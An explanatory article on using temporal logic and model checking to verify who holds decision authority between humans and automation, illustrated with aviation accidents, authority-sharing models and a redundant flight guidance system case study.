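# Formal verification of who holds decision authority in human-machine systems

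## Decision authority, temporal logic and model checking

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a model of a system has a stated property. Most of its early uses were in computer hardware and concurrent programs. Researchers have since applied it to systems that people and machines command together, where it can settle the narrow question of whose command takes effect when a pilot and an autopilot, or a user and a software agent, send conflicting commands to the same resource. **Decision authority** is a party's standing to have its command take effect over another party's command to the same resource. The party that has this standing at a given moment is the **holder**.

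In April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R was approaching Nagoya with the first officer flying by hand. In a list of causes posted online by the US Federal Aviation Administration, Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission (2022) found that the first officer accidentally triggered the lever that selects go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing. The crew then engaged the autopilots with that mode still active, and the first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward to continue the approach. The wheel moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, while the autopilot moved the horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface that carries them, fully nose-up. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed.

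The first officer controlled the aircraft's elevators while the autopilot controlled its stabiliser, so both were commanding pitch and neither command overrode the other. The crew could have disengaged the autopilot mode, but FlightGlobal reported that they tried to override the autopilot by hand and it compensated for their input. In most modes, the trim switches on the control wheel would have disconnected the autopilot. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, noted that in land and go-around modes those switches neither disconnected it nor moved the stabiliser. The current US rule for airliner autopilots, *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), forbids an autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force. It also requires a quick disconnect on both control wheels and a display of the current mode.

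### Authority, autonomy, capability and responsibility

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a design choice that need not follow from the agent's capabilities. An autopilot that flies for hours without pilot input is autonomous in this sense, but it still loses authority as soon as a pilot presses the disconnect button.

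Capability doesn't confer authority either. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from engineers at ExxonMobil, rates what an AI agent can do on one scale and what it may do on another. It compares the agent to an employee who is fully able to do a task but must still ask first. An agent's capability sets the maximum permission it can have, and the paper describes a data engineering agent with a high capability rating that the company deliberately holds to a lower level of permission.

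Responsibility is harder to separate from authority. On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado, and Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that picks an airport and lands there, engaged automatically. According to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the two pilots were conscious, chose to leave the system engaged, and stood ready to resume manual control. Autoland meanwhile broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. Autoland was flying the aircraft, but under US law the pilot in command is both directly responsible for its operation and the final authority over it (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, judged that the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed for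 a bad landing, whether or not they had the information they needed to supervise the system. One party can therefore be responsible for an outcome while another party's commands take effect. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) likewise lists authority, responsibility and accountability separately among the things a party transfers when it delegates a task.

The King Air flight also shows why the definition of authority includes a resource. The pilots could take back the flight path by cancelling Autoland, but they apparently could not change radio frequency while keeping Autoland flying. The Air Current describes a recording in which one of them said they could talk only on the emergency frequency. The pilots therefore had weaker authority over the radio than over the flight path. Some formal definitions use degrees of authority to capture such differences,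 but a yes-or-no version is enough to introduce the tools.

### A toy handover system

A toy system with one resource, one human and one machine has three states: the human is in control, the machine is in control, or the machine has requested a handover that the human has not yet accepted. The third state needs a rule about who holds authority, and flight training has one. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) attributes numerous accidents to misunderstandings about who had control, and recommends a spoken exchange in three steps. A student who is giving the aircraft back keeps flying until the instructor says "I have the flight controls." The toy system follows the same convention, so the machine keeps authority until the human accepts.

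| State | Holder | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| human (start) | Human | human (nothing changes); machine (the human engages it) |
| machine | Machine | machine (nothing changes); pending (the machine requests a handover) |
| pending | Machine | pending (no answer yet); human (the human accepts) |

This is a small transition system, which *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) defines as a set of states, one or more start states, the allowed moves between states, and labels recording which basic facts are true in each state. Here each state's only label is its own name, so "machine" is short for "the machine is in control and no request is open". A **trace** is the ordered record of one run, such as human, human, machine, machine, pending, human. The theory usually treats runs as endless, so that trace is the start of a longer one.

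### Temporal logic

**Temporal logic** is a formal language for statements about what holds at different points in a run. Amir Pnueli proposed it for reasoning about programs in the 1970s. The version in widest use, linear temporal logic (LTL), adds four operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→):

- G p: p holds always, at this step and every later one.
- F p: p holds eventually, now or at some later step.
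- X p: p holds at the next step.
- p U q: q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it.

Until and next are the basic operators. "Eventually p" means "true until p", and "always p" means "not eventually not p". Some texts write □, ◇ and ○ for G, F and X. An LTL formula is true of a run if it holds from the run's first state, and true of a system if it is true of every run the system can produce.

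Computation tree logic (CTL) is a branching-time logic. It treats the future as a tree of possible runs and puts a path quantifier before each temporal operator, either A ("on all paths from here") or E ("on some path from here"). In *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) explain that AF p means that p is inevitable, while EF p means only that p is possible.

| Formula | Meaning in the toy system | Verdict |
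|---|---|---|
| G (machine → X ¬human) | Control never drops from the machine to the human without a request first | True |
| F machine | The machine eventually gets control | False: the human may never engage it |
| X (human ∨ machine) | No request is pending at the second step | True |
| G (pending → (pending U human)) | A request stays open until the human takes control | False: it may stay open forever |
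| AF machine | On all paths, the machine eventually gets control | False |
| EF machine | On some path, the machine eventually gets control | True |
| AG EF human | From every reachable state, some path leads to the human being in control | True |

The failure of the "until" formula surprises people because some English speakers think "she waited until he came" leaves room for him never coming. In LTL, p U q requires q to hold at some point.

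AG EF human has the same form as an example from Clarke and colleagues, the claim that a system can always be restarted. They point out that LTL cannot express this claim. An LTL formula is evaluated on one run at a time, and a single run contains no information about the alternatives that were open along the way.

### How a model checker searches

**Model checking** is an automatic search of every reachable state of a model to establish whether a formula holds. Clarke and Emerson, and independently Queille and Sifakis, proposed it in the early 1980s. For a rule like G (machine → X ¬human), the search can run forwards from the state human. It adds every state one move away (machine), then every state one move from there (pending), and stops when no move leads to a new state. At each state it checks the outgoing moves against the rule. Checking all three states and six moves covers every possible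 run, including infinite ones.

To check AG EF human, the checker searches backwards. It first collects the states where the human is in control, then adds any state with a move into that collection, first pending, then machine. The collection then contains every reachable state, so the formula is true.

The path that the formula requires exists, but the human can't choose it, because the only way out of the machine state is a request that only the machine can make. That verdict therefore doesn't mean that the human can always take control back.

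The obvious repair is a disconnect button, which adds a move from machine straight to human. This move is **pre-emption**, which means taking authority from the current holder without its consent. The first formula fails when it is checked again on the repaired system. The model checker returns a **counterexample**, a run that violates the formula, in which authority goes from human to machine and back to human. Clarke and colleagues say counterexamples are so valuable for debugging that some people use model checkers only to find them.

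In this counterexample, the system works as intended: the human pressed the button and got control. The rule against unrequested changes of control was written for a machine that quits without notice, but it also forbids the human from choosing to take control. The rule needs an exception for the button, and the model needs a label for when someone presses it. A counterexample shows that the model violates the formula, but someone still has to decide which of the two is wrong.

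### Safety, liveness and vacuous truth

The run human, machine, human violates its formula within three steps, and no later step can undo the violation. The formula is a **safety property**, a statement that something bad never happens, and any violation of such a property appears in a finite trace.

The formula G (pending → F human) requires that the human eventually gets control after every request. This is a **liveness property**, which states that something good eventually happens. The toy system violates it with the run human, machine, pending, pending, and then pending forever. No finite part of that run is a violation, because however long the request has been pending, the human might still get control at the next step. A model checker can find the endless run because the model has finitely many states and an endless run can be written as a loop.

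One way to make the formula true is to assume that the human never ignores a request forever, and to prove the property only for runs that meet this assumption. The proof is then sound, but it depends mostly on the assumption about human attention. The alternative is to set a deadline, such as "the human takes control within ten steps of a request". This is a safety property, and the designer must add a state for what happens when the ten steps run out.

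A worse way to make G (pending → F human) true is to delete the move from machine to pending in the original toy system, without the disconnect button. The machine then never requests a handover, and the human never regains control after engaging it, yet the formula is true. This is **vacuous truth**, where a formula holds only because its condition never arises in the model. It occurs because "if p then q" means "not p, or q" in logic. A simple safeguard is to check EF pending first, to make sure that requests can happen.

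A formula can be true by a similar accident if it leaves out G, the "always" operator. *Formal Analysis of an Authority Transfer Protocol for UAVs* (Rodrigues, 2024), a master's thesis on handing drones from one ground station to another, introduces the logic with a traffic light that starts at red and goes to green, then yellow, then red. Rodrigues explains the example formula "green → X red" as a check that every green light is followed by red. In this model green is followed by yellow, but the formula is still true because without G it applies only to the first state, where the light is red.

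### State explosion and what a model leaves out

A system of *n* components with *m* states each can have as many as *m*ⁿ combined states. The toy system has only three states, but thirteen independent copies of it, one for each of thirteen resources, have about 1.6 million combined states. Clarke and colleagues put the comfortable range for listing states one by one at around a million. Counters also increase the number of states, and a ten-bit timer can multiply it by 1,024. This growth is called **state explosion**, and in the worst case it is probably unavoidable.

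Researchers cope with this by storing huge sets of states in compact symbolic form, treating interchangeable components as one, or leaving out detail that seems irrelevant. Physical quantities such as speed and altitude are a separate difficulty because they vary continuously. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (2013), Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu wrote that the available techniques could handle no more than about half a dozen continuous variables.

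A proof about a model may not hold for the real system if the model leaves out detail. Bolton and colleagues warn that an invalid model can hide real problems as well as produce imaginary ones. Every state in the toy system has exactly one holder, so "the human and the machine are never both in control" is true by construction. But at Nagoya, the A300's first officer was moving the elevators while the autopilot moved the stabiliser, and the toy has no state for that. A model with separate entries for the two surfaces could represent the conflict, but only if its builder had thought to separate them.

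### Proving, synthesising and monitoring

Model checking takes a finished design and either confirms that it satisfies a formula or gives a counterexample. **Synthesis** starts from the formula and, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe it, produces either a control strategy that satisfies the specification in every run or evidence that no such strategy exists. The model must therefore record which moves belong to the controller and which belong to its surroundings, a distinction that AG EF human does not capture. In the toy system, the machine decides whether to request a handover and the human decides whether to accept. If an engineer asks only for a machine controller that guarantees G (pending → F human), a controller that never makes a request would be a correct result. To rule it out, the engineer has to add a formula that specifies when the machine must make a request.

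A **runtime monitor** checks the actual trace against a formula while the system is in use, and may raise an alarm, block an action or switch controllers. It needs to store only the previous state to detect an unrequested change of control, so state explosion is much less of a problem. It also checks the real system's behaviour, whereas a proof covers only the model, though it still depends on sensors and software to report correctly who is in control. Because a monitor checks only one run, it can detect that the human did not get control back within ten steps, but the trace alone does not show whether the human could have done so.

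## Writing rules about authority as logical formulas

The toy system gives a party either all of the authority over a resource or none of it. It leaves out whether the party without the resource can take it from the holder or has to wait. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority sharing in human-robot systems*, built this difference into a definition meant for robots, drones and autopilots alike. An agent X has authority over a resource R relative to another agent Y, and that authority has three parts:

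- **Access**: X may use R to reach a goal, but may have to wait until Y releases it.
- **Pre-emptability**: X may use R as soon as it needs to, taking it from Y if necessary.
- **Control guarantee**: once X controls R, Y cannot take it away.

Agent X may be able to pre-empt agent Y but not agent Z, so a model needs a separate authority relation for each resource and each pair of agents.

The third part, the guarantee, isn't really a step above the second, although the three are supposed to be rising degrees of authority. In *Détection et résolution de conflits d’autorité dans un système homme-robot*, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais define the guarantee as the other agent's inability to pre-empt. Two agents can therefore both have a guarantee if neither can pre-empt the other, and neither has one if both can pre-empt.

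The definition comes with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places to show which conditions currently hold. This one has six places and one token. Each place represents a joint state of the two agents, and each move of the token raises or lowers one agent's authority by one step.

| Human | Machine | Who can take the resource from whom | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Pre-emptability | The human cannot use it at all | One-sided |
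| Access | Pre-emptability | The machine from the human | One-sided |
| Access | Access | Neither; each waits for the other to release it | Cooperative |
| Pre-emptability | Pre-emptability | Each from the other, indefinitely | Competitive |
| Pre-emptability | Access | The human from the machine | One-sided |
| Pre-emptability | No access | The machine cannot use it at all | One-sided |

Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, count every state except the cooperative one as a potential conflict. That classification is doubtful for a cockpit, because a pilot in the cooperative state has to wait for the autopilot to release control. The US requirement for a quick disconnect exists to prevent that wait.

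The net also shows how authority can pass between the operator and the robot. In an example from Mercier and colleagues, a robot has access to its own steering and the remote operator can pre-empt it. The operator then drives so close to an obstacle that the robot breaks its safety distance. The net allows only two routes for transferring authority to the robot. The robot's software takes the first, raising the robot to pre-emptability and then lowering the operator to access. Between those two steps, each can take the steering from the other. The reverse order would pass through the cooperative state, where the robot would have to wait for the operator to let go.

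### A catalogue of rules

In the formulas below, h means the human holds the resource, and m means the machine does. These are separate labels, so a state can carry both or neither, which was impossible in the toy system. "Press" means the human is pressing the disconnect button, and "raise(x, y)" means x raises y's level of authority.

| Rule | Formula | A trace that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Never two holders | G ¬(h ∧ m) | {m}, {h, m} |
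| Never no holder | G (h ∨ m) | {m}, { } |
| Every request gets an answer within ten seconds | G (request → F[0,10] answer) | A request at 0 s and no answer by 10 s |
| The machine never hands over without notice | G ((m ∧ X h) → (notice ∨ press)) | {m}, {h} |
| The machine never raises its own authority | G ¬raise(machine, machine) | {m}, {m, raise(machine, machine)} |

The first two rules together require exactly one holder, a property commonly checked when verifying flight guidance systems. Both rules depend on what counts as a resource. At Nagoya the first officer held the elevators and the autopilot held the stabiliser, so each surface had one holder and neither rule was broken. To detect that conflict, a rule must link the two surfaces, such as G (h(elevators) ↔ h(stabiliser)).

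The rules also depend on what "holds" means. Mercier and colleagues mention an autopilot that disconnects itself without the crew noticing. If h means that the crew are entitled to fly, h is true and the second rule is satisfied even though nobody is flying the aircraft. This case violates the rule only if h means that the crew are giving commands.

The deadline needs **metric temporal logic** (MTL) because LTL counts steps, and a step has no fixed length. MTL, which Ron Koymans introduced, attaches a time interval to each operator. In an example from *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words*, "eventually" with the interval [3,4] means that something will hold between three and four time units from now. The label "answer" has to include a refusal, or the formula would oblige the human to accept every handover. The case where nobody answers needs its own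 rule, such as G (request → (F[0,10] answer ∨ F[10,12] stop)), which gives the machine two seconds to begin a safe stop.

The notice rule fixes the formula that failed in the toy system because of the disconnect button. It lets control pass to the human without notice if the human is pressing the button. But a notice that appears a tenth of a second before the transfer would satisfy the rule. A forward-looking version that requires five seconds is G (start → (G[0,5] m ∨ (m U[0,5] press))). After a notice starts, the machine keeps control for five seconds or until the human presses the button, whichever comes first. It would be more natural to look back from the transfer and check when the notice began, but that is risky because MTL with past operators is undecidable in one of its standard semantics, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

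The rule against self-granted authority still allows a pilot to press the button and take control without asking anyone, because the pilot already had pre-emptability. In the Petri net, pressing the button changes who is using the resource but does not move the token, whereas a self-grant does. By this test, the robot in the steering example breaks the rule, since the software that raised its authority is part of the robot. A designer who wants that behaviour has to write an exception for it, then prove that the robot cannot trigger the exception at will.

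The formula is also easy to get around. If the machine raises a helper program's authority and the helper then raises the machine's, neither has raised its own authority. Logics of delegation deal with such chains.

### Can the human always take over?

The obvious formula for "the human can always take over" is AG EF h. The toy system satisfied this formula even before it had a disconnect button, when the human could do nothing until the machine made a request. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2003), in *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*, attribute this problem to CTL-like logics having "no notion of agency". No CTL formula can require that a particular party be able to bring something about.

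In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) say that CTL expresses "collaborative possibility", since all the parties might have to cooperate to reach a given state. Their **alternating-time temporal logic** (ATL) expresses "adversarial possibility". It replaces CTL's quantifiers A and E with ⟨⟨S⟩⟩, where S is a set of parties. The formula ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F h means that the human has a strategy that leads to h whatever everyone else does. A strategy is a function that picks the party's next move based on the history of states so far. CTL's E is the special case where S contains every party, and its A is the case where S is empty.

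As in synthesis, the model has to record who chooses each move. In the original toy system, without the button, the human chooses in the state "human" (engage the machine or not) and in "pending" (accept or keep waiting). The machine chooses in "machine" (carry on or request a handover). The checker again works backwards from the states where the human is in control, but it now has two tests for adding a state:

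- If the human chooses there, at least one move must lead into the collection.
- If the machine chooses there, every move must lead into the collection.

The search for states from which the human can guarantee reaching "human" starts with "human" itself and adds "pending", because the human can accept there. It can't add "machine", because the machine can stay there by never making a request, whatever the human does. Since "machine" is reachable, AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F human is false. AG EF human is still true, because every reachable state has some path to "human".

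With the disconnect button, the human and the machine choose at the same time in the state "machine", and pressing the button leads to "human" whatever the machine does. This makes the ATL formula true, along with the stronger AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩X human, which requires that the human can always have control at the next step.

Simultaneous choices bring in a subtler failure. Suppose there are two disconnect switches, and the machine can inhibit either one but not both:

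| | Machine inhibits switch 1 | Machine inhibits switch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human presses switch 1 | Machine keeps control | Human gets control |
| Human presses switch 2 | Human gets control | Machine keeps control |

The human has no sure way of taking over, even though the machine has no sure way of preventing it. Alur and colleagues use a model with the same structure to show that "the others cannot prevent it" is a weaker claim than "this party can force it". The two claims are equivalent when only one party chooses at a time, so a modeller who simplifies a system by making the parties take turns can prove a guarantee that the real system lacks.

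ATL can also express the degrees of authority. The human can pre-empt the machine if AG (m → ⟨⟨human⟩⟩X h) is true, and has a control guarantee if AG (h → ⟨⟨human⟩⟩G h) is true. In the competitive state, the first formula holds but the second fails, because the machine can immediately take the resource back whatever the human does.

Some failed formulas become true under a **fairness assumption**, which rules out runs where a party neglects an option forever. In a model by Alur and colleagues, a train asks to enter a crossing and a controller may grant, deny or delay the request. The train can't guarantee that it gets in unless the controller must grant infinitely often whenever it has infinitely many chances to do so. A weaker assumption, that the controller may not forever ignore an option that stays open continuously, isn't enough. Each denial sends the train back to its starting state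 and closes the option, so the controller can refuse forever without breaking the assumption. A software agent that asks a human for approval is in the train's position, but its designer usually wants the human to be able to keep refusing. The designer wants to prove another of the paper's formulas, that the controller can keep a train without a grant out of the crossing.

### Knowing that one has authority

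A pilot may hold authority without knowing it. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge extended ATL with an **epistemic operator**, K, taken from the logic of knowledge, to express what each party knows. The model lists which states each party cannot tell apart, and K_human p is true in a state if p is true in every state that looks the same to the human.

If an autopilot disconnects without a warning, the pilots cannot tell whether it is flying or they have control. Once they have control, h is true but K_human h is false, which violates the rule AG (h → K_human h). A display that differs between the two states fixes this. The proof then assumes that the pilots notice everything on the display, which is optimistic, given that Mercier and colleagues found robot operators who missed such alerts.

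Knowledge of one's abilities is harder to express. Suppose that in one mode only a switch on the control wheel disconnects the autopilot, in another only a button on the panel does, and the pilot can't tell which mode is active. One of the controls works in each mode, so ⟨⟨human⟩⟩X h is true in both. K_human ⟨⟨human⟩⟩X h is therefore also true, meaning that the pilot knows there is a way to take over. But the pilot doesn't know which control to use, and neither works in both modes.

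The formula is too permissive because an ATL strategy may depend on parts of the state that the pilot can't see. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge considered requiring a strategy to choose the same move in states that look alike to the agent, but concluded that no formula of their logic seems to express this requirement. It has to be part of the definition of a strategy, and checking then takes much more computation.

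### Permitted and able

These definitions mix two meanings of authority. Mercier and colleagues define access and pre-emptability as rights, while Tessier and Dehais describe them as what an agent can do. *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions* (Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues, 2019) adopts the first meaning, defining authority as what an actor is allowed to do, and distinguishes it from who performs a task and who answers for the outcome.

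Either permission or ability can exist without the other. ExxonMobil's data engineering agent had abilities it was not permitted to use, while the King Air's pilots were permitted to change radio frequency under Autoland but apparently could not.

Georg Henrik von Wright gave **deontic logic**, the logic of obligation and permission, its modern form in 1951. It adds an operator O for "it is obligatory that", and defines "p is permitted" as ¬O ¬p. O p can be true while p is false, because rules get broken. A designer can therefore write rules for what should follow a breach, such as requiring a machine that acts without approval to report it. If a model has no moves that break the approval rule, the reporting rule is vacuously true. The Petri net has this limitation, because an agent without the right to a resource never obtains it in the model.

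A simpler way to get much of the same effect is to add an ordinary label, "violation", to every state that a forbidden move leads to. The logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed a reduction of this kind in the 1950s. "The machine is able to act but not permitted to" then becomes ⟨⟨machine⟩⟩X act ∧ ¬⟨⟨machine⟩⟩X (act ∧ ¬violation), which an ATL checker can handle without modification.

A rule about what the human is able to do isn't enough to distinguish approval from veto. On a widely used ten-level scale of automation, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Bouzekri and colleagues judge that authority lies mostly with the computer at both levels, though the human can take it by refusing. The ATL formula ⟨⟨human⟩⟩G ¬act is true at both levels, because a human who always refuses can stop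 every action. But if the human does nothing, a level 6 system acts and violates G (act → approved), while a level 5 system waits.

### What the richer logics cost to check

| Logic | Worst-case cost of model checking |
|---|---|
| CTL and ATL | Proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula |
| ATL with knowledge operators | Polynomial |
| ATL*, which allows any LTL formula after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ | Doubly exponential, but polynomial in the model for a fixed formula |
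| ATL where each strategy belongs to one party with a partial view | Exponential |
| ATL where parties with partial views cooperate | Undecidable |

The figure for knowledge operators comes from van der Hoek and Wooldridge, and the others from Alur and colleagues. By these figures, checking that "the human can force it" is in theory almost no harder than checking that "some path exists". Alur and colleagues warn that state explosion affects ATL as it does CTL, and that working out a single step of a game from a compact description of the system can be harder than the same step in CTL. Tools for the more expressive ATL* are still appearing, including *ATL\*AS* (2025).

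How hard it is to check a deadline rule depends on which part of MTL the rule uses. Ouaknine and Worrell, in *Some Recent Results in Metric Temporal Logic*, found that the difficulty ranges from polynomial space to undecidable across fragments of the logic, and that common rules, such as requiring a response within a fixed time, need at most exponential space. Separately, Alur and other co-authors banned intervals that pick out a single instant, such as "exactly ten seconds later". Under that ban, checking rules with intervals that start at zero, like the [0,10] in the catalogue, takes only polynomial space.

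Partial views are the main obstacle to checking such rules. Whether one pilot with an incomplete display can force a takeover is decidable in exponential time, but whether a captain and a first officer who see different displays can do it together is generally undecidable. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2018) attributes the difficulty to strategies that combine a partial view with memory of everything seen so far. Without memory, the problem is decidable but still hard. *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023) cites a proof that it is complete for a class at least as hard as NP. Excluding memory may matter little for emergency controls, because a startled pilot has some chance of following a takeover procedure that depends only on the current display.

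## Proving that exactly one party is in command

A system can easily satisfy the rules "never two holders" and "never no holder" if it stores the holder's name in a single place. Redundant computers have no such place, because each keeps its own record of which is in command, and the records can differ while a message travels between them. Miller, Whalen and colleagues (2005) worked through this problem for an aircraft's flight guidance system in *A Methodology for the Design and Verification of Globally Asynchronous/Locally Synchronous Architectures*.

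The system compares the aircraft's position, speed and attitude with the desired values and computes pitch and roll commands, which the autopilot turns into movements of the control surfaces. The system has two guidance computers, one for each side of the aircraft. Normally one, the **pilot flying side**, is active and the other is a silent spare. The pilots swap the roles by pressing a transfer switch, often because they are changing navigation source. In critical phases such as approach and go-around, the system enters independent mode, in which both computers are active. The autopilot then averages their commands if they roughly agree, and otherwise disconnects and alerts the pilot.

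So the two candidates for authority are both machines, and the humans choose between them with the switch. The engineers wanted to prove three rules, which they describe as realistic but not complete:

| Rule | Reason | CTL formula |
|---|---|---|
| At least one computer is active | The pilots and autopilot always need valid guidance | AG (active(left) ∨ active(right)) |
| Exactly one computer is the pilot flying side | Outside independent mode, only one should supply guidance | AG (flying(left) ↔ ¬flying(right)) |
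| In independent mode, both are active | The autopilot needs two sets of commands to compare | AG ((ind(left) ∧ ind(right)) → (active(left) ∧ active(right))) |

A full guidance system is far too large to check, so the model keeps only the logic that decides which computer is active. It treats independent mode as an input that can change at any step, so a proof holds however the real aircraft computes that mode. Each computer has a "flying" flag and follows three instructions:

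- If its flag is false and it detects a press of the transfer switch, it sets the flag to true.
- If its flag is true and it detects that the other computer's flag has just changed from false to true, it sets its own to false.
- It is active if its flag is true, or if both computers are in independent mode according to its latest information.

Under these instructions, the new holder takes the role before the old one gives it up. The design risks a moment with two holders to avoid a moment with none.

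### A one-step overlap

In the first, idealized version of the model, both computers run in lockstep on a shared clock, nothing fails, and a message takes one step to arrive. The model checker NuSMV proved that at least one computer is always active in this version.

The exactly-one rule failed in a single step. The pilots press the switch while the left computer has the role. The right computer sets its flag to true, but the left one doesn't receive the update until the next step, so for one step both flags are true.

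The engineers couldn't remove the delay because each computer's flag would then depend on the other's at the same instant, creating an illegal circular definition in the model. Miller and colleagues concluded that no change to the model could satisfy both this rule and the at-least-one rule. They asked the system's safety engineers, who said that a lapse of one step was acceptable. If P stands for "exactly one computer is the pilot flying side", the relaxed rule is AG (¬P → AX P), which means that whenever P is false, it is true at the next step. The checker proved the relaxed rule. The formula limits how long each lapse lasts but not how often lapses happen, so a run in which P was false at every second step would satisfy it.

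The rule about independent mode needed a definition first, because each computer has its own independent-mode input and nobody had said what it meant for the whole system to be in that mode. The engineers decided that both inputs had to be true at the same time. The rule then failed in three steps:

1. Both computers are in independent mode and active. A press of the switch has just made the right one the pilot flying side.
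2. The left computer gives up the role. The right one drops out of independent mode, but the left one hasn't received this news and stays active.
3. The right computer re-enters independent mode. The left one now receives the news from step 2, which is out of date, and becomes inactive.

At step 3 both computers are in independent mode and only one is active. The checker proved that this lapse also lasts at most one step, and the safety engineers accepted it too.

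### Two quick presses without a shared clock

In many real systems, each computer has its own processor and clock. To model this, the engineers gave a separate clock to each computer and to each of the two channels between them. A component runs only when its clock ticks, and the checker can use any pattern of ticks, including ones with long gaps. The channels have no queue, so if a value changes twice between ticks, the first change is lost.

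A limit of one step no longer means much here, because a computer may not run at all during that step. The new limit is one **communication cycle**, the time the channel needs to pass on a change plus the time until the receiving computer acts on it. For a change that starts on the left, the formula is:

AG ((¬P ∧ left ticks) → A[¬channel ticks U (P ∨ AX A[¬right ticks U P])])

If P is false when the left computer runs, the formula requires nothing until the channel runs. From the step after that, P must be true again by the time the right computer runs. The formula includes AX because a message takes one step to pass through the channel.

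The engineers wrote a mirror image of this formula for changes that start on the right and joined the two with "or", which makes the combined formula weaker than its description. Because (a → b) ∨ (c → d) is equivalent to (a ∧ c) → (b ∨ d), the formula applies only at steps where both computers tick. Joining the halves with "and" would be too strict, because a change on the right needs to be communicated in only one direction. A better version would apply whenever P is false and either computer ticks, and would require one of the two deadlines to hold. The formula as printed can still catch a permanent disagreement if both computers tick together at some point.

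Miller and colleagues say that the formula stays true if a message never arrives, but it would be false under the standard meaning of "until". The discrepancy disappears if every clock eventually ticks, which they mention as an implicit assumption about the channels.

The at-least-one rule still held at every step. The exactly-one rule failed even in its relaxed form, in this run:

| Event | Left flag | Right flag | Left flag as last received by the right computer |
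|---|---|---|---|
| Start | True | False | True |
| The pilots press the switch, and the right computer takes the role | True | True | True |
| The left computer receives the news and gives up the role; the right one isn't running | False | True | True (out of date) |
| The pilots press the switch again, and the left computer takes the role back; the right one still isn't running | True | True | True |
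| The right computer runs again and reads the left flag | True | True | True |

The right computer gives up the role only when it detects the left flag change from false to true. That change happened while the computer wasn't running. The flag was true when the computer last read it and is true now, so the computer detects no change and keeps the role.

Both flags then stay true forever, since neither can change from false to true again. The pilots can't fix this by pressing the switch, because only a computer whose flag is false responds to a press. An error in how the two computers exchange messages has therefore left the pilots unable to choose between them. Miller and colleagues call it disquieting that they probably wouldn't have found the problem without automated verification.

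### The acknowledgement signal

The run depends on the second press taking effect before the right computer has caught up with the first. The engineers prevented this by adding an acknowledgement signal to each computer. The signal is normally true for the pilot flying side, and it works as follows during a transfer:

1. The right computer takes the role and keeps its acknowledgement false.
2. The left computer receives the news, gives up the role and sets its own acknowledgement to false.
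3. The right computer receives this and sets its acknowledgement to true.
4. The left computer receives that, and only then can it respond to the transfer switch.

In the failed run, the second press came before the right computer had reached step 3. With the repair, the left computer ignores that press, the right computer catches up when it next runs, and the two agree. The checker then proved the relaxed exactly-one rule. The rule about independent mode held within one communication cycle under both the old and new logic.

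The repair slightly reduces the pilots' control, because pressing the switch during a transfer now has no effect. If a message takes a long time to arrive, the switch does not work until it does. Checking the three rules would not reveal this, because none of them requires the switch to work. A system in which the left computer always kept the role and ignored every press would satisfy all three in their relaxed forms. To exclude it, an engineer would need a further rule, for example that a press changes the roles within one communication cycle if the two computers agree at the time of the press.

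### When a computer fails

The last version of the model lets either computer fail at any moment. A computer that fails becomes inactive immediately and sends its failed status to the other, which then becomes active if it wasn't already.

If both computers fail, neither provides guidance. The engineers excluded this case because a reliability analysis found it sufficiently unlikely. But a single failure can also break the rule that at least one computer is active at every step. If the only active computer fails, neither is active until the spare receives a message about the failure. The safety engineers accepted a gap of up to one communication cycle.

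The exactly-one rule survived unchanged, but it guarantees less than it did. The engineers' changes affect which computer is active and leave the flying flags alone. A failed computer can apparently keep its flag while the spare supplies the guidance, so "the pilot flying side" no longer identifies the computer whose commands take effect. (Whether the pilots know which computer is guiding the aircraft is a separate problem.)

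The two computers can't both be active if one has failed, so the engineers redefined independent mode to require two working computers.

| Rule | Shared clock | Separate clocks | Separate clocks, at most one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one computer is active | Always true | Always true | False for up to one communication cycle |
| Exactly one is the pilot flying side | False for up to one step | False for up to one cycle, after the repair | Same as without failures |
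| In independent mode, both are active | False for up to one step | False for up to one cycle | False for up to one cycle, with the mode redefined |

All of this covers only failures in which a computer goes silent and reports that it has failed. The model doesn't include a faulty computer that keeps sending wrong commands.

### How long may command be ambiguous?

The original rules contained no durations. "Exactly one side shall be the pilot flying side" presumably seemed complete until the counterexample was found. Model checking could show that the overlap was unavoidable and how long it lasted, but not whether it was safe. Because of the proof, the safety engineers had to decide that explicitly.

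Whether a brief overlap in command is safe depends on what the two parties do during it. Two guidance computers with similar inputs will usually produce similar commands, so a brief overlap probably does little harm. A pilot and an autopilot may disagree about whether to land, so an engineer who reused the rule limiting overlap to "one communication cycle" would need to justify it again for them.

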